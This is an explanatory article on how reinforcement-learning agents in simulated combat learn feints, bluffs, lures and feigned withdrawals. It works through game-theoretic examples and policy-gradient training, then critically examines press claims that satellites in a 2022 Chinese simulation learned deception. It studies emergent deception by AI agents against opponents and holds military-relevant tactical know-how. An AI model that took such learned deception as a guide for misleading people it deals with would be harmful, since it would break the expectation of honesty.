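# Deceptive and provocative tactics learned by reinforcement-learning agents in simulated combat

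## What are these agents, and what counts as misleading or provoking?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error, using a numerical score as feedback. In simulated combat, the program, called an agent, controls one side of a fight, such as an aircraft, a drone, a satellite, or an army in a game. Training changes the agent so that its side wins more often. Some agents learn moves that resemble old tricks of war, although no programmer wrote those moves. They begin an attack and break it off, or fly away and then turn on the pursuer. Reports have called some of these moves deception, including one from a simulated chase between satellites. Whether a move is deceptive depends partly on what the opponent expected, which a recording of the fight does not always show.

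Such agents have practical uses. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, write that simulated enemies in pilot training behave so predictably that instructors have to steer much of what they do by hand. They also write that an agent that explores with few restrictions may help develop new tactics, so an unexpected manoeuvre is sometimes what the user wants. Much of the research concerns pursuit-evasion games, in which one side tries to catch the other. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A review of reinforcement learning approaches for pursuit-evasion games*, list tactical combat, unmanned systems and spacecraft interception among the typical applications. They write that older mathematical methods often struggle when the participants' behaviour is highly uncertain.

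### One simulated fight

For example, a reinforcement-learning agent might fly the blue aircraft in a simulated duel between two fighters, blue and red. Several times a second, the simulator gives the agent an observation, which consists of blue's speed, height and heading, and whatever blue's radar picks up of red. The agent returns an action, such as a turn, a change of throttle or a missile launch. The simulator then works out what happens next and sends back a number called a reward. In the simplest design, the reward is 0 at every step and 1 at the end if blue has won. Each complete fight is called an episode. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In most recent work, the policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights.

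Training increases the expected discounted return. The return is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Expected" means averaged over chance events and the opponent's possible actions. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

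The same arithmetic applies to a detour. Suppose a direct attack takes blue 15 steps and wins 60% of the time, and turning away first adds two steps. The slower attack has the higher expected return if it wins more than about 61.2% of the time. If γ were 0, the agent would count only the immediate reward and could never gain from a detour.

At the start the agent acts almost at random. In one common type of algorithm, called actor-critic, a second network learns to estimate the return from each situation. When an action leads to a higher return than estimated, the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make that action more probable in similar situations, and when the return is lower, it makes the action less probable. Over many episodes these small corrections can add up to elaborate manoeuvres. But the correction reflects only that a turn away came before more wins than expected. It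 has no term for why the turn worked or, in the plain design, for what red thought was happening.

An untrained agent acts at random and seldom wins, so it learns little from a reward that arrives only at the end. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. In the duel, blue might receive a small reward for each step it spends behind red. With these additions, a designer can end up rewarding a manoeuvre without meaning to.

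### Two sides that both learn

With a decision-maker on each side, the duel becomes a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both players act, and a reward for each player. Most simulated fights between two sides are also zero-sum, or close to it. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) uses one number for both one player's gain and the other's loss. For example, if blue gets 1 for winning, red gets −1.

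To blue, red is part of the environment. The chance that a left turn leads to a good position depends on how red flies, and as Murphy points out, that chance shifts during training if red is learning too. Self-play creates this shift by design, because the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, or against an opponent that learns at the same time. How to interpret a result therefore depends heavily on the opponent. If red follows a fixed script that always chases, blue can learn to run and turn, but the trick may not work against a red that has learned from repeated losses to it.

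Neither pilot sees everything, a condition called partial observability. Blue may not know how many missiles red has left, or where red is when it is out of radar range. An ideal player would keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden situation, and update it with each observation. Calculating this exactly is infeasible in all but small problems, so most agents use a compressed memory of what they have observed. That memory and the policy together serve the same purpose as a human pilot's guess about the enemy.

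A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third, so that neither can predict the other's move.

### Five kinds of manoeuvre

The words for tricks in combat are older than the software and people use them loosely. In the senses that suit trained agents:

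- A feint is a movement that makes the opponent prepare for an action that does not follow. Two drones dive at the north side of a base, the defenders move their guns north, and the drones pull away.
- A bluff is acting as a stronger or differently placed player would act. An aircraft with no missiles left flies head-on at its enemy, as an armed one would, and the enemy breaks off.
- Bait is an apparent opportunity or weakness that exposes the opponent who takes it. A lone tank crosses open ground, and the guns that fire at it give away where they are.
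- A feigned withdrawal is a retreat that draws the enemy into pursuit and then reverses. A squadron runs, its pursuers string out behind it, and the squadron turns on the nearest.
- A provocation is an action whose value lies in the response it draws from the opponent, whether or not it misleads. A cheap drone approaches a defended post until the defenders spend an expensive missile on it.

These tactics overlap: a feigned withdrawal is usually also bait, since the retreating side exposes its back to attack. Military definitions are sometimes narrower. *Army Support to Military Deception* (Department of the Army, 2019), the US field manual on the subject, defines a feint as an offensive action that involves contact with the enemy, and a demonstration as a show of force without contact. The distinction hardly matters for a simulated drone, and "feint" in the wider sense covers both.

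In the definition of a bluff, "differently placed" includes "weaker". The manual lists techniques for amplifying a force's signatures, the traces that enemy sensors pick up, to make it seem larger, and for suppressing them to make it seem smaller.

A bluff needs something hidden in the present situation, like the empty missile rails. A feint can work even when red sees blue's position perfectly, because red may still not know which way blue will turn next.

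### Misleading without provoking, and the reverse

To mislead an opponent is to lead it to a false conclusion. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) defines deception similarly, as causing an untrue belief, and concludes that anyone who studies it needs a model of what the opponent believes. In the paper's very simple model, the opponent counts how often the other player has made each move, assumes that the future will resemble the count, and picks the best reply. A player who knows this can repeat one move until the opponent has settled on the reply that suits the player, and then switch to another move. A "belief" here is the prediction on which the opponent's next move depends, so software can have a false belief without having a mind.

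Human armies have fallen for the same scheme. The Department of the Army gives the example of Egypt, which mobilised its reservists twenty-three times before it attacked Israel in 1973.

Provoking an opponent is different from misleading it, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a bomber flies openly towards a city to make the defenders' fighters burn fuel. The defenders know what it is, where it is going and what it can do, and they launch their fighters because they have to. The bomber has provoked them without making them believe anything false. Now suppose a drone flies up a valley below the radar horizon. The defenders wrongly believe the valley is empty, so they carry on with their patrol.

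The drone did not provoke the defenders, because they would have flown the same patrol without it. The bomber did, because their fighters would otherwise have stayed on the ground. Military planners do count the defenders' staying where they were as a result. The manual requires that a deception plan lead its target to a decision "to act or not act", and treats a plan that only changes beliefs as insufficient. But if carrying on as before counted as a response, every successful concealment would be a provocation, and the word would no longer distinguish the two.

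Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, define deception as distorting a target's perception of reality by hiding truths, conveying falsehoods, or both, so concealment counts as misleading. Formal definitions differ on whether to include concealment and on whether the deceiver must intend the false belief.

Many of the manoeuvres that interest researchers both mislead and provoke. A feigned withdrawal, for example, provokes a pursuit by creating a false impression. Observers who see a pursuit can therefore easily infer that the pursuer was misled, even though the recording shows only the pursuit.

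### Unprogrammed, surprising, misleading

Accounts of these agents tend to conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that nobody programmed a manoeuvre, that it surprised the researchers, and that it worked by misleading the opponent.

A manoeuvre is emergent, meaning that nobody programmed it, if training produced it and it was not scripted, present in recordings of human pilots that the agent learned to imitate, or specifically rewarded. This depends only on how the manoeuvre got into the policy, so one can settle it by reading the code, the training data and the reward, without watching any fights.

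Designers can deliberately program an agent to mislead. Lewis and Miller built an agent that has to reach a destination while an observer tries to guess which of several destinations it is heading for, much as a commander might want to move troops without revealing where. At each step, the agent discards the actions that make too little progress and favours the remaining one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It measures uncertainty as entropy, −Σ P log₂ P, where P is the probability that the observer gives to each destination. With two possible destinations, an observer split evenly between them has an entropy of 1 bit, and one who is 90% sure has about 0.47 bits. The agent estimates these probabilities using its own model of the observer. Its route to the real goal was only 1.1 times as long as the shortest one. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls work of this kind, in which designers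 build in the deceptive objective, "deceptive reinforcement learning", and treats deception that emerges unintentionally as a separate phenomenon.

A strategy can surprise researchers without misleading the opponent. *Visibility Optimization for Surveillance-Evasion Games* (2020) includes a game in which two pursuers and two evaders move around a single round obstacle, all at the same speed. The neural network learned a strategy that the paper calls smart and surprising, in which each pursuer guards one of two opposite corners of the map. The strategy works by position, so evaders who knew the plan beforehand would still find a pursuer at each corner. Surprise also does not mean that the play was especially strong. The network won 59.9% of 162 games in that set-up, while a search procedure built on one of the paper's distance-based strategies won 73.5%.

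*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example of the reverse combination, behavior that is misleading but expected. In Stratego, a board game between two armies, neither player can see the ranks of the other's pieces. The program DeepNash learned the game by playing against itself, and the paper presents its bluffs as something one would expect from a good player. In one position, DeepNash chased an enemy 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece, as the powerful 10 might. The opponent brought up its Spy, the piece that can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout.

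The paper infers the opponent's belief from that move, and the inference is a good one because a Spy has little reason to be near an unknown attacker unless the attacker is the 10. Simulated flight seldom provides such clear evidence. An opponent that turns to follow a retreating aircraft may believe the retreat is real, or may expect the aircraft to turn back and still judge the chase worthwhile.

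## Why would an agent rewarded only for winning learn to mislead?

An agent rewarded only for winning will learn to mislead if misleading wins more fights. Misleading often can win more fights, because an opponent that acts on an inference does worse when the inference is wrong. A game small enough to solve by hand shows how much an agent can gain this way.

### A bluffing game

An attacker approaches a defended post. It is strong or weak with probability 1/2 each, and only the attacker knows which. It can withdraw or advance, and if it advances, the defender can yield or fight. The game is zero-sum, and the table gives the attacker's gain:

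| | Defender yields | Defender fights |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker advances | 1 | 2 |
| Weak attacker advances | 1 | −2 |
| Attacker withdraws | −1 | −1 |

A strong attacker should always advance, since it gains at least 1 by advancing and loses 1 by withdrawing. The weak attacker's choice is harder. Let b be the probability that it bluffs by advancing, and f the probability that the defender fights when it sees an advance.

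If the weak attacker never bluffs, every attacker that advances is strong, and the defender does best to yield each time. The attacker gains 1 when strong and loses 1 when weak, which averages 0. If the weak attacker always bluffs, the defender learns nothing from an advance and does best to fight each time. The attacker gains 2 when strong and loses 2 when weak, which again averages 0.

Bluffing some of the time does better than either. The attacker's average gain depends on the defender's reply:

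- if the defender always yields: ½ × 1 + ½ × [b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1)] = b
- if the defender always fights: ½ × 2 + ½ × [b × (−2) + (1 − b) × (−1)] = (1 − b)/2

The defender will choose whichever is lower. As b grows, the first amount rises and the second falls, so the attacker's guaranteed average gain is highest when the two are equal. This happens at b = 1/3, where the gain is also 1/3.

The same reasoning determines f, the probability that the defender fights. A weak attacker gets (1 − f) × 1 + f × (−2) = 1 − 3f by advancing and −1 by withdrawing, and these are equal when f = 2/3. If the defender fought less often, weak attackers would do best to advance every time, and if it fought more often, they would do best never to advance. The Nash equilibrium is therefore b = 1/3 and f = 2/3.

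The weak attacker gains nothing by bluffing, since it averages −1 whether it bluffs or not, but its bluffs help the strong attacker. If the weak attacker never bluffs, the defender always yields to the strong attacker, which gains 1. Bluffing makes the defender fight the strong attacker two thirds of the time, when it should have yielded, and this raises the strong attacker's average to 5/3.

In this equilibrium, the defender correctly believes that three quarters of the attackers that advance are strong. But when a weak attacker advances, the defender raises its estimate of the probability that the attacker is strong from 1/2 to 3/4, which is further from the truth, and yields to it a third of the time.

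Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* describes nearly the same game at a card table. One player holds either a sure winner or a sure loser and may bet or check. If that player bets, the other may fold or call. Their *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* traces such models to Borel's book of 1938 and to von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), long before any program could learn to bluff. The bluffs in Stratego follow the same logic in a far larger game.

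### Feints and reaction time

A feint can work without any hidden strength because the defender needs time to react and stop. Suppose an attacker breaks left, then turns right just as a defender starts left to block it. The defender takes 0.3 s to react, during which it accelerates left at 10 m/s². It travels ½ × 10 × 0.3² = 0.45 m and reaches a speed of 3 m/s. Braking at the same rate takes another 0.3 s and another 0.45 m. The defender therefore stops 0.9 m out of place and can't start moving right until 0.6 s after the attacker turned.

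In general the error is aτ², where a is the acceleration and τ (tau) is the reaction time. Halving the reaction time to 0.15 s cuts the error to a quarter, about 0.23 m. An error of 0.9 m can save an attacker if the defender has to touch it, but makes little difference against a missile with a range of kilometres.

The sum leaves out the time and distance the attacker loses by making the false move and undoing it. If the attacker loses as much as the defender does by mistakenly responding, the feint may gain nothing. Feints work best when the false move takes much less time and distance than the response it provokes. For instance, an aircraft has to roll before it can turn, so it can roll as if to turn while barely changing course.

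If the defender waits until it is sure, an attacker that really is going left gets a head start. The defender has to weigh that risk against the risk of moving too soon, much as it did with the bluff, except that the hidden fact is now the attacker's next turn.

### When a feint gains nothing

In many chases, a good enough defender can ignore feints altogether. Mathematicians usually treat a chase as a differential game, in which the state (the positions and, in some models, the speeds) changes continuously as both sides steer. Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020), in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*, call Rufus Isaacs the father of the subject. A feedback strategy in such a game is a rule that picks a player's action from the current state. Write J(A, D) for the attacker's result when it follows rule A and the defender follows rule D. The pair A\*, D\* is a saddle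 point if, for every other A and D,

J(A, D\*) ≤ J(A\*, D\*) ≤ J(A\*, D)

The left-hand inequality means that no attacking rule, including one that feints, does better against D\* than A\* does. The defender's rule responds to where the attacker is, not to where it seems to be heading. If the attacker breaks left, the defender moves only as far as the new position requires, and it responds at once when the attacker comes back. The defender never has to guess, and the attacker has usually wasted time.

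Garcia, Casbeer and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Pursuer Multiple Evader Differential Games*, solved a game of this kind, in which pursuers defend a border against slower evaders. When both sides play their best, everyone runs in a straight line at top speed. Each side can calculate where the other should aim, and a player that departs from its best strategy only helps its opponent.

There are small exceptions. At some positions two plans are equally good for the attacker, and the defender briefly can't tell which to counter. Most simulators add another exception by making both sides choose at the same instant, once per time step, so each side reacts at least one step late. With steps of 0.1 s and an acceleration of 10 m/s², the formula aτ² gives an error of only 0.1 m, so a feint can gain little.

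The argument therefore holds only if both sides see the full state and respond without delay, a saddle point exists, and the defender plays its saddle-point strategy. Feints become worthwhile when one of these conditions fails, which in practice means the opponent is slow, poorly informed or still learning.

### Late information and hidden speed

Isaacs (1955) asked how a target should move when the marksman sees its position only after a delay. In the simplest non-trivial example he could find, the marksman has no optimal strategy.

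Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag* describes a game between a ship and a bomber. At each time unit the ship must move one place left or right along a line. The bomber sees every move, but its bomb takes two time units to fall. If the ship tosses a fair coin for each move, it is back where it started after two moves half the time, so the bomber can aim there and hit with probability 1/2. The ship does better if it keeps its last direction with probability 0.62 and reverses with probability 0.38. After two moves it is then two places ahead with probability 0.38, in its old place with probability 0.38, and two places behind with probability 0.24, so the bomber can hit no more than 38% of the time wherever it aims.

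Delay can also remove the saddle point. In a dissertation at Purdue University, Qian proved that a broad class of pursuit games has a saddle point, then gave an example in which delay leaves the game without a value. This means that the most one side can guarantee itself is less than the lowest payoff the other side can hold it to. But delay doesn't always have this effect. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) gives equilibrium strategies for one attacker against one defender that sees only the attacker's past positions.

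*Deception in Differential Games* (Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest case of a poorly informed opponent. A gun turret stands at the centre of a circle, and two attackers try to reach the circle's edge. The turret captures an attacker by pointing at it, but it turns at a limited rate, so it has to choose which one to take first. Both attackers have the same top speed, either low or high, and the turret doesn't know which. From some starting positions, turning clockwise captures both attackers if they are slow and neither if they are fast, while turning anticlockwise captures exactly one in either case.

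Fast attackers can exploit this by moving slowly at first. Until one of them exceeds the slow speed, the turret cannot tell whether they are fast or slow. If it tries to capture both attackers, it captures neither, whereas it would have captured one had it known their speed. The turret in this game can choose a strategy that allows for this trick, but from certain starting positions the attackers can still force it to guess.

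*Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a defender that moves freely across a plane and two attackers with different top speeds. From some starting positions, the attackers again do better by holding back than they would if the defender knew their speeds. The paper's numerical maps show that such positions are common.

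In both games, the attackers score only for getting through, unlike the evader in *Desensitization and Deception in Differential Games with Asymmetric Information* (2023), whose payoff includes a term for deception. A reward for winning is therefore enough to make misleading worthwhile. But people derived these strategies by analysis, so the results don't show whether an agent would find them by trial and error.

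### How training finds such moves

Actor-critic training belongs to a family of methods called policy gradient. After an agent takes action a on observation o, the algorithm changes the policy's weights in proportion to

(G − V(o)) × ∇ log π(a | o)

Here G is the return that followed, V(o) is the critic's estimate of that return, and π(a | o) is the probability the policy gave the action. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | o), is the direction to change the weights to make the action more probable. The opponent affects this calculation only through its actions, which influence G and later observations.

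When the weak attacker faces a defender that fights 40% of the time, advancing earns 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2 on average, while withdrawing earns −1. Advances therefore tend to beat the critic's estimate, and training makes them more common. The agent learns to bluff even though the algorithm never calculates what the defender would infer from an advance.

A feint is harder to find because it takes several actions in the right order. If an untrained agent picks at random from five actions, a particular run of six comes up on average once in 15,625 attempts. But a feint can develop gradually. A brief swerve may pull the defender slightly out of place and win a few more fights. Training then makes the swerve more common, and the agent tries slightly longer ones more often. If each small extension wins more fights than the last, the swerve can grow into a full feint. If the early versions only waste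 time, the agent may never learn the feint, which is one reason changes to the reward affect which tactics appear.

A trained network might still contain something like a model of the opponent. Predicting the defender's actions helps predict the return, so training may produce internal signals that track those actions. But the algorithm doesn't require such signals, and a successful feint isn't evidence that they exist.

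The algorithm can also credit the wrong actions, because a win raises the probability of the actions that led up to it, including those that made no difference. Averaging over many fights removes most of these errors, but a useless movement can survive if it barely affects the agent's chance of winning. A manoeuvre that looks like a feint may therefore not help the agent win.

### Why tactics come and go

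So far the defender has stood still while the attacker learned. When both learn, the bluffing game behaves differently. Averaged over strong and weak attackers, the attacker's gain is

(f + 2b − 3bf)/2

The slope of the attacker's gain with respect to b is (2 − 3f)/2. This is positive when the defender fights less than 2/3 of the time, so the attacker then learns to bluff more. The slope with respect to f is (1 − 3b)/2, which is negative when the weak attacker bluffs more than 1/3 of the time. The defender does better when the attacker's gain is smaller, so it then learns to fight more.

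Suppose the weak attacker rarely bluffs and the defender usually yields. Bluffing then works better for the attacker than withdrawing, so b rises. Once b passes 1/3, the defender does better to fight, so f rises too. When f passes 2/3, bluffing becomes worse for the weak attacker than withdrawing, and b falls. Once b is back below 1/3, the defender does better to yield, so f falls until bluffing is again the better choice. If both players follow these slopes in very small steps, the pair (b, f) circles the equilibrium and never reaches it. Larger steps move the pair further from the equilibrium.

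Researchers have seen the same motion in other small games. In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), a simple learning rule circles the equilibrium of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The paper's proposed method settles close to the equilibrium. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) reports similar circling in rock-paper-scissors, although the average over time approaches the equilibrium. So the long-run mix of tactics can be close to the equilibrium even if the policy at any one moment is not.

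Games like these are non-transitive, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as games where one strategy can beat a second and the second can beat a third, but the first fails to beat the third. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that plain self-play trains each new version to beat the latest one, on the assumption that it will also beat all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game, a long series of such improvements may add up to no improvement. The paper says that cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and StarCraft. Murphy writes that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, but can oscillate in games with imperfect information and leave policies that are easy to exploit.

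A feint can go through the same cycle. Defenders that rush to block an attack lose to feints, so they learn to wait. Against defenders that wait, feinting only delays the real attack, so attackers stop doing it. The defenders then learn to rush again. Whether a researcher sees feints therefore depends on when training stopped. A policy saved at one point may feint constantly and one saved later may never do so, although neither is the better fighter overall.

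### Luring an opponent that keeps count

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* studies play against an opponent that is still learning. This opponent counts past moves and picks the best reply to that record, without accounting for the possibility that the player is tricking it. The paper's "deception bonus" is the difference between the most a player can earn by any sequence of moves and the most it could earn by announcing a fixed set of probabilities and sticking to them.

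By this standard, the weak attacker's bluff is not deceptive, because the attacker could announce that it bluffs a third of the time and still get the same average result. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* therefore calls random bluffing unpredictability, and reserves "deception" for play that builds a false expectation and then exploits it.

One of its examples is a version of matching pennies. The player shows heads or tails. The opponent can call heads or tails, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or pass for a tiny certain gain. The player's best announced plan is to show each side half the time, which earns nothing. Suppose the player instead alternates, starting with tails. When heads and tails have come up equally often, the opponent passes. When tails is one ahead, the opponent calls tails, but the player shows heads. After winning the first two rounds,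 the player wins every second round, for a total of 51 over 100 rounds. The opponent loses because it ignores the order of the moves, and it could call every round correctly if it noticed the alternation.

In another of the paper's games, the player has to give up an immediate payoff to earn more later. Always choosing the move with the best immediate payoff earns it 1 a round. If it alternates that move with one that earns nothing, the opponent changes its reply, and the player collects a prize every second round. With a prize of 10, that averages 5 a round.

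The paper also proves that the bonus can be zero. If the opponent has one action that is best whatever the player does, no history of moves will change its reply. The bonus can also be arbitrarily large if the payoffs are large enough.

Finding the best lure can be very hard. The paper gives exact methods for small games and for opponents with short memories, but in general, even getting within a constant factor of the best possible payoff against this opponent is NP-hard. This means no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. In one game where the player has only five actions, luring the opponent into a mistake and collecting the prize takes 12,901 rounds. An agent exploring at random is very unlikely to find that sequence, so trained agents are more likely to learn short, simple lures.

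A player that doesn't know the opponent's rule can still learn to exploit it. The paper proves that over a long game the player can earn about half the best possible payoff if the rule comes from a known list, the opponent has limited memory, and a blank move worth nothing to either side can clear that memory.

To see how often deception helps, the researchers generated random games and ran 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where both sides could gain together, and in zero-sum games it grew with the number of available actions. Simulated fights are mostly zero-sum and offer many actions, which suggests that they favour deception. But this result applies to an opponent that counts moves and suspects nothing, and the paper cites earlier research on learning rules that allow no bonus.

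Agents in ordinary self-play also have less scope to mislead than the player in these theorems. Their return stops at the end of the episode, so training gives them no credit for losing one fight to teach the opponent a bad habit for the next. They can build a false expectation only within a single fight, and only in an opponent that remembers some of it. An opponent without memory can still fall for a feint, because it reacts to the attacker's present movement, and if its policy is also fixed, it will never learn to stop falling for it.

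## What happened in the satellite chase that was reported as deception?

In April 2022, Xu Xusheng, Dang Zhaohui, Song Bin and colleagues published a study in the journal *Aerospace Shanghai* in which three satellites learned, entirely in simulation, to capture a fourth. Chen (2022) reported on it in the South China Morning Post that June, under the headline *China develops AI that ‘can use deception to hunt satellites’*. The study's own title names the game and the training algorithm but doesn't mention deception.

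According to Chen, the target learned over many rounds to detect the approaching hunters and fire powerful thrusters to escape. The three hunters then left their original course, as if giving up. One of them suddenly changed course again and released a capturing device from less than 10 metres away. Dang, a professor of astronautics at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, called this "spectacular". The descriptions of the manoeuvre, the reward and the stages of training all come from press reports.

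If the target relaxed because the hunters seemed to be leaving, this was a feigned withdrawal. But the hunters could have flown the same path for other reasons, some of which come from how the researchers trained them.

### How MADDPG trains four satellites

The researchers based their method on MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) introduced MADDPG for agents that cooperate, compete or do both.

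In the standard version, each satellite has its own actor and critic. The actor, written μ, is the satellite's policy and outputs a thrust command. The policy is deterministic, meaning that the same observation always produces the same command, so training adds random noise to make the satellite try alternatives. The critic, written Q, uses the observations and actions of all four satellites to estimate its own satellite's return. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that competing agents need separate critics because their rewards differ.

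Training repeats four steps:

1. All four actors choose a thrust. The simulator moves the satellites and computes a reward for each. The algorithm stores the observations, actions, rewards and next observations in a memory called a replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of stored steps. For each one, it computes a better estimate of hunter 1's return, y = r₁ + γQ₁′(o′, a₁′, a₂′, a₃′, a₄′). Here r₁ is hunter 1's reward, o′ stands for everyone's next observations, and a₁′ to a₄′ are the actions that the actors would choose next. The mark on Q₁′ means a slowly updated copy of the critic. The next actions come from similar copies of the actors, which keeps y from jumping about.
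3. It adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared error (Q₁(o, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) − y)².
4. It adjusts the actor's weights so that hunter 1's action moves in whichever direction raises Q₁, with the other satellites' actions held fixed.

It then makes the same updates for the other three satellites. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) gives the critic's error in this form for two opponents.

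Suppose hunter 1 loses 0.02 for fuel in one step, γ is 0.99, and the copied critic's estimate for the next situation is 0.60. Then y = −0.02 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.574. If the critic's estimate was 0.50, training raises it slightly. Suppose also that the critic's estimate is 0.50 for a burn that changes the hunter's speed by 1 m/s and 0.51 for a burn of 0.9 m/s. Training then shifts the actor towards the weaker burn.

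Including every agent's actions in the critic's input makes it easier to train while opponents are changing. Given those actions, including the target's, the laws of motion determine where every satellite goes next, even if the opponents' policies have changed. The long-run value of a position still changes as the other agents improve.

In standard MADDPG, no single commander directs the satellites. After training, each one uses only its own actor, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes. Chen writes that the AI "ordered" the hunters to veer off, which suggests a single commander. With this method, the three hunters would have turned away because training had fitted their separate policies to one another.

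This method could produce a lure. A hunter's critic can learn to assign a higher value to being near a drifting target than to being near one that is firing its thrusters. If the target tends to stop thrusting when the hunters turn away, the value of turning away rises, and training makes the hunters more likely to do it.

### What the researchers rewarded

In MADDPG, the simulator computes rewards from a formula that the designers wrote, and the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise describes the critic as an estimator of one agent's expected return. Chen instead writes that an AI "critic" judged each round at its end and gave out rewards and penalties, and EurAsian Times' *China Brings ‘Star Wars’ To Reality!* repeats this. The mistake matters because an AI judge might have favoured cunning play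 for its own sake, which a fixed formula would do only if its designers had written that into it.

According to Chen, the hunters lost points for using more fuel, taking too long or colliding with a teammate. Chen and Asia Times both report that the target gained when the hunters were penalized. Chen gives these scoring terms as examples, so the full formula may have contained others, presumably including one for capture. Neither account gives the size of any penalty.

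None of the reported reward terms favours misleading the target. If the full formula also had no such term, the manoeuvre was emergent. But the formula directly rewarded the hunters for saving fuel and keeping out of each other's way, and either goal could make a hunter change course.

### How the chase developed

Chen reports that both sides played badly for the first 10,000 rounds, with penalties far exceeding rewards. The hunters improved faster and had the advantage after about 20,000 rounds. Dang said this was probably because they worked as a group. The target then learned to avoid their simple tactics. Later the hunters developed what Chen describes as collaboration, forward planning and deception. The team said the target had "no room for mistakes" after more than 220,000 rounds.

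It isn't clear when the hunters learned the retreat. Asia Times places their comeback after 220,000 rounds, but Chen gives that number only for the final state of the contest. So they may have learned it at any point in the 200,000 rounds after they first took the lead.

The advantage shifted between the hunters and the target at least twice, as it does between the two learners in the bluffing game when they circle their equilibrium. With more training, the target might have learned to keep its distance from hunters that seemed to be leaving. Neither account reports a longer run or a test of the final hunters against a target they had not trained with, so the retreat may have worked only because of a weakness in this particular target.

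### Did the hunters mislead the target?

Neither press account describes what the target did when the hunters turned away, so it is unclear whether the retreat worked as a lure. It did so only if the target responded to it, perhaps by cutting its thrust, and that response made the target easier to catch. Chen writes of a trap but describes only the hunters' movements.

The reported reward gives some reason to doubt that the target would have relaxed. Chen mentions a fuel penalty for the hunters but none for the target. If thrusting carried no penalty for the target, it had little reason to stop when the hunters left, unless its propellant was limited.

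The hunters also had a simpler reason to change course. Once the target had fired its thrusters, their old course no longer led to it, so they would have had to change course even if the target could not detect them. Shutting off their engines and waiting for a better moment to burn may have used the least fuel.

A satellite that shuts off its engines can look as if it is retreating. Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer (2026), in *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games*, give the standard equations for the motion of one satellite relative to another nearby. Suppose a hunter is 1 km behind a target on the same circular orbit, gives itself a push of v metres per second towards the target, and then coasts. After t seconds it has moved

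forward: (4v/n) sin(nt) − 3vt

upward: (2v/n)(1 − cos(nt))

where n is 2π divided by the time of one orbit in seconds. With a push of 1 m/s and an orbit of 95 minutes, the hunter has gained about 430 m after 11 minutes and risen about 450 m. Then it starts to fall back, because the push put it on a higher orbit, which takes longer to complete. On a plot centred on the target, it would seem to approach, veer upwards and give up, all without a second burn.

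Over one minute, though, the same path rises only about 4 m, so coasting explains the reported retreat only if the retreat took many minutes. Neither press account gives its duration.

Saving fuel can also decide a chase. Eddy and colleagues simulated one pursuer and one evader across 90 combinations of the two satellites' capabilities, using steering methods that ranged from simple feedback rules to a search through possible future moves. The ratio of the two sides' propellant budgets decided most encounters. Against five of the six evader methods, the choice of pursuer method changed the probability of capture by 10% or more in at most 15 of the 90 combinations. The simulated satellites weren't trained agents, and three hunters can do things that one cannot. Still, a hunter that coasts while the target burns fuel gains a propellant advantage, which often mattered more in these games than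 the steering method.

Steering mattered much more in the second game, in which a guard protects a fixed point from an attacker. Against attackers that could reach the point, a better guard policy raised the probability of a successful defence by at least 10% in 56 to 74 of the 90 combinations. So the chase result doesn't mean that clever manoeuvres are useless in orbit generally.

The hunters may also have retreated to get into better positions. Three hunters on nearly the same course leave most directions open to the target, and they can cover more of them by separating. This can work even if the target knows the plan, as with the pursuers who guarded opposite corners of the map in the surveillance game. The collision penalty also discourages all three satellites from coming within 10 metres of the same object at the same time. The reported ending, in which all three pull away and one comes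 back, would avoid that risk.

The time penalty is slight evidence that the detour wasn't an accident, because a wasted detour would have lost the hunters points. But saving fuel, gaining position or lulling the target could each have made up for the lost points. The detour could also have had more than one of these benefits, since hunters that coast to save fuel may also lull the target.

Neither Chen nor Asia Times reports a check that would rule out these explanations, such as retraining the hunters without the fuel penalty or replaying the chase with a target that can't see them turn away. The press accounts therefore support the claim that the hunters learned an effective manoeuvre, but not that it worked by deception.

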